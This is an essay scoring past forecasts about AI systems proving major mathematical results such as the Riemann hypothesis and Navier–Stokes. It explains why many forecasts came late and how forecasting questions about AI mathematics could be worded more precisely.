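The Brier score rewards honesty. If the true probability is p, the expected score works out as

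```
expected score = (f − p)² + p × (1 − p)
```

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is smallest when f equals p. The other term comes from chance, so even the best possible forecast can score badly on a single question.

The table scores the forecasts described so far and three others, counting a problem as solved when a proof became public.

| Event | Forecast | Happened? | Brier score |
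|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins olympiad gold by 2025 | Christiano, 8% | Yes | 0.85 |
| Same | Yudkowsky, 16% | Yes | 0.71 |
| AI solves or helps to solve a Millennium problem by 2027 | LEAP experts, 10% | Yes | 0.81 |
| Another Millennium problem solved before 2028 | Metaculus, 58% | Yes | 0.18 |
| AI solves one of 129 conjectures before 2027 | Manifold, October 2025, 18% | Yes | 0.67 |
| Same | Manifold, April 2026, 29% | Yes | 0.50 |
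| Someone proves the Riemann hypothesis by 2028 | Manifold, February 2026, 25% | Yes | 0.56 |
| AI solves a Millennium problem by June 2025 | Manifold, January 2025, 8% | No | 0.006 |
| Same | Metaculus, 1% | No | 0.0001 |

Most of the scores for events that happened are worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50% to every question. But the rows in the table are not all independent tests, because AI progress in 2026 was much faster than most people expected, which made several of the forecasts score badly at once.

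### When a question has no fixed date

Some forecasts give a date instead of a probability. Häggström reports that the central estimate on Metaculus for the Riemann hypothesis was 2035 days before Alpöge announced his proof. According to Mowshowitz, it had been in the 2040s in July. In November 2025, the median on a separate Metaculus question with 21 forecasters was December 2059. Terence Tao suggested 2050 about a month before the proof.

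A median of 2035 means that the forecasters gave an even chance to a proof before that date, with some of that probability on the next few months, so they didn't rule out 2026. Such a forecast's score should depend on how much probability it gave to the period in which the event happened. For example, Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) had a median of December 2035 for an AI's solution to a Millennium problem, but it also gave a 26.5% chance of one before 2030. If an AI does solve one before 2030, the forecast's Brier score for that date will be 0.54.

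If only the median is available, a rough calculation can fill the gap. Suppose that a proof is equally likely to come in any month until someone finds one, with a median nine years away. The chance of a proof within the next 40 days is then

```
1 − 2^(−40 / (9 × 365)) ≈ 0.8%
```

Mowshowitz reproduces a conversation in which Claude put the probability of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". The Metaculus median implied a probability about 17 times higher, and even that median predicted a proof far too late. When Claude reviewed its mistakes, it identified the biggest as overlooking why somebody might be asking.

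A forecasting question can also have no date because it is about who will do something, not when. In November 2025, 230 forecasters on *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) put the chance at 38%. Their forecast depended on whether AI would solve the problem before people did, not on how fast AI would improve in absolute terms.

### Why were so many forecasts late?

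One possible explanation is that people extrapolated too cautiously from competitions. After the olympiad results of July 2025, Litt wrote that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" on the horizon (quoted in Willison, 2025). He pointed out that contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, whereas good research takes months or years. That difference is real, but it was a poor guide to how soon AI would progress from competition problems to research. OpenAI's model disproved the unit-distance conjecture ten months after the olympiad results, and the Riemann proof came 16 months after them.

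Forecasters could have taken the pace of progress in competitions as a warning. Shortly before the 2025 olympiad, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* noted that the best general-purpose models could solve two of the six problems in a similar American contest. Weeks later, two unreleased models each solved five of the six olympiad problems.

Litt explains that he expected models to need the same skills as people. In 2025 they already had more mathematical knowledge than any human but produced no good research, so he concluded that they lacked some essential abilities. Some of these were easier to acquire than he had thought, and others were unnecessary because the models could make up for lacking them with what they did better than people. This explanation fits the evidence well, since it also accounts for why the models are so much better at some kinds of mathematics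 than at others.

Litt's view changed quickly as results came in. In January 2026 he still put current models at "about the level of a contest problem", according to *The Month AI Conquered Math* (Alberto, 2026). In First Proof's initial round that winter, OpenAI's model appeared to prove five of ten research lemmas and Google DeepMind's Aletheia six. Litt told Scientific American that the results were better than he had expected (*As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*).

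Forecasters may also have missed Navier–Stokes, which took thousands of agents, because they thought about what a model could do in an ordinary session and forgot that a company could spend millions on one problem. This doesn't explain why they missed the August results, which cost about $200 each. Besiroglu and Litt had a budget of $100,000 per paper in mind, so they knew inference could be expensive, but they did not foresee how little of it some results would need.

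Secrecy also played a part, because outsiders who judged AI by testing the available products were always somewhat behind. When OpenAI announced its olympiad result, it said it did not plan to release a model at that level "for many months", in a statement that Redwood Research quotes. The unit-distance disproof, the Navier–Stokes proof and the Riemann proof all came from models that the public could not use.

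But secrecy can explain a delay of months, not nine years. Navier–Stokes and the 722 October manuscripts were public knowledge by November 2026, but the Metaculus estimate for the Riemann hypothesis was still 2035. Insiders may not have known much more. OpenAI's Noam Brown said in August that the company had tried other major problems without success. Anthropic announced progress on a related problem that month, and Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the Riemann hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". The timeline in Alpöge's letter does not begin until October.

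Some of the forecasts were old. Mowshowitz warns that many Metaculus users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so the real expectation just before the proof was probably somewhat earlier than 2035. Slow updating made the platform's published number less accurate, but it doesn't necessarily reflect badly on forecasters who had stopped paying attention.

Finally, some forecasts suggest a later date for a proof than forecasters expected, because the question required more than a proof. Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* also required peer review and publication in a prestigious journal. In February 2026, the market's probability of "no proof" was 75%. Part of that may have reflected doubt that a journal could finish its review in time, but with only 16 traders, it is impossible to say how much.

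None of these explanations is enough by itself. Litt's seems the strongest for forecasts made in 2025, because it applies to cheap results as well as expensive ones. For the forecasts that were still years out in November 2026, forecasters' slowness to update must have mattered more, since most of the evidence was public by then.

### Forecasts that were too early

Forecasts that proved too pessimistic are easier to find, because people share them when a famous problem is solved. Forecasts that proved too optimistic get less attention, because people rarely write about a deadline that passes without a result. A fair sample has to include both.

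In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem within ten years. EQP's result in algebra, a reasonable candidate for such a theorem, came in 1996, 28 years after their deadline.

Recent examples are milder. In January 2025, traders in Manifold's *Will an AI System Solve One of the Remaining Millennium Prize Problems* put the chance at 8%. The market had a deadline of June 2025 and resolved "no". The forecast for an almost identical Metaculus question, *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* (clearthis and Caracoa), was 1%. That looks better in hindsight, but a single "no" is hardly evidence against a forecast of 8%, since events with that probability fail to happen 92% of the time.

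In October 2025, traders on Manifold gave a 17% chance that AI would solve one of 129 conjectures before 2026, and an 18% chance that it would do so before 2027. The first figure was too high for a period of less than three months. Together, the figures implied only a 1% chance that the first solution would come in 2026, which was far too low, since AI solved one that year.

After the Riemann proof, some forecasters may have overcorrected. Mowshowitz quotes a report that the odds on real-money prediction markets of someone resolving P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% in a week. P versus NP, another Millennium problem, is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. The market odds of a verified answer within 37 days were 16%. Mowshowitz thinks 5% had been too low, but that the jump was an overreaction and 16% was too high.

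Other forecasts of fast progress remain unresolved. Jacob Hilton, an AI researcher, wrote in about 2025 that superhuman mathematical AI would plausibly arrive in the late 2020s or early 2030s. He says in *Jacob Hilton's Shortform* that, if anything, he underestimated the pace. He may be right, but AI had not surpassed people at every part of mathematics by December 2026, so his original dates could still prove correct.

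A better test of whether forecasters are biased would score every question about machine mathematics that one platform opened before a set date. Choosing questions by whether their answers became famous makes forecasters seem to underestimate the pace of progress more than they do.

### How to write a better question

Many of the existing questions would be hard to resolve even with all the facts known, often because it is unclear what counts as a solution. According to MathWorld, the Clay Mathematics Institute described Navier–Stokes as "apparently" settled on 11 September 2026, but it awarded no prize and still lists the problem as active. For the Poincaré conjecture, about seven years passed between Perelman's last preprint and the prize. A question about when a problem will be solved can therefore resolve years before a question about when the prize will be awarded.

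Solflare's market *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* counts only the official award, and its rules normally exclude counterexamples and disproofs. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result shows that smooth motion can break down, which some people would call a disproof, so traders could argue about whether it counts even after an award. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University went on to announce a stronger solution in November. A forecasting question about who solved the problem would have to specify which version of the result counts.

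Careless lists of problems also cause errors. The Manifold question with the June 2025 deadline includes "the Diophantine Equation" among the six remaining Millennium problems and leaves out P versus NP. The market on 129 conjectures avoids this kind of error by using a dated version of a public list.

Autonomy is harder to define. Manifold's *Will an AI model write the proof to the Riemann Hypothesis* allowed the AI to use the internet, and a commenter pointed out that it could then copy a human proof. That would have made the question almost the same as whether anyone would prove the hypothesis. Manifold's question on the year of an AI solution has stricter rules, under which people may design and train the model but may not add new mathematical insight. Alpöge's choice of which two ideas to combine would probably disqualify the Riemann proof under those rules.

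Even the $100,000 bet, which is unusually precise, did not at first specify whether the cost of failed runs counted towards the limit. A commenter on Besiroglu's market asked whether a few successes from several thousand runs at $100,000 each would be enough, or whether the expected spending per paper had to be within the limit. If 1,000 such runs produced two successes, each run would be within the limit, but the cost per success would be $50 million. Someone who replied favoured the stricter reading and suggested checking it with Besiroglu.

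The wording of a survey question can also cause errors. Discussion under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* led LEAP to correct its report because one question had asked panelists to predict what the panel would later conclude, rather than what would happen. The two probabilities can differ greatly. If every panelist is 70% sure of an event, nearly all of them may expect the panel to choose "yes".

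A question that avoids most of these problems might read:

> Before 1 January 2029, will one AI system prove or disprove at least ten of the FrontierMath Erdős problems that were open on 1 January 2027, at an inference cost of at most $1 million for all its attempts at all of them?

It would need some further rules:

- **Cost.** The total is the API-equivalent cost in nominal dollars, with failed attempts included. If the model has no public price, the price of its developer's most expensive public model applies.
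- **Autonomy.** The team publishes its prompts before the runs begin. After that, people may restart a crashed program but may not give hints or decide which problems deserve more effort.
- **Verification.** Experts agree on a Lean statement of each problem in advance, and two independent checkers must accept the proof. If a statement turns out to be a misformalisation, the problem leaves the list.
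- **Date.** The proof counts from the day it becomes public, whether or not a journal has accepted it.
- **Disputes.** A named person who has no money on the outcome decides unclear cases.

The budget is $100,000 per success, as in the bet, but here it also covers failed attempts. The rule for unreleased models is only a convention, but without one a company could report any figure it liked.

The question is limited to one kind of mathematics. Specifying a task more precisely may take a question further from what people want to know. Manifold's *Will AI be better every human at proving Math theorems* is much less precise. It asks whether a publicly available AI is more likely than a human mathematician to solve "a typical nontrivial open mathematical conjecture" in the same time. That is close to what Litt and Besiroglu were discussing, but nobody can observe those two probabilities directly,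 so the answer depends on the judgment of the student who wrote the question.

Asking forecasters several precise questions is more useful than asking one vague one. They could give probabilities for the same list of problems under each combination of a total budget ($100,000, $1 million or $10 million) and a deadline (2028, 2029 or 2030). The nine answers would show whether they expect progress to come from cheaper inference or from greater spending. They would also reveal careless forecasts, because a larger budget or a later deadline can never lower the probability.
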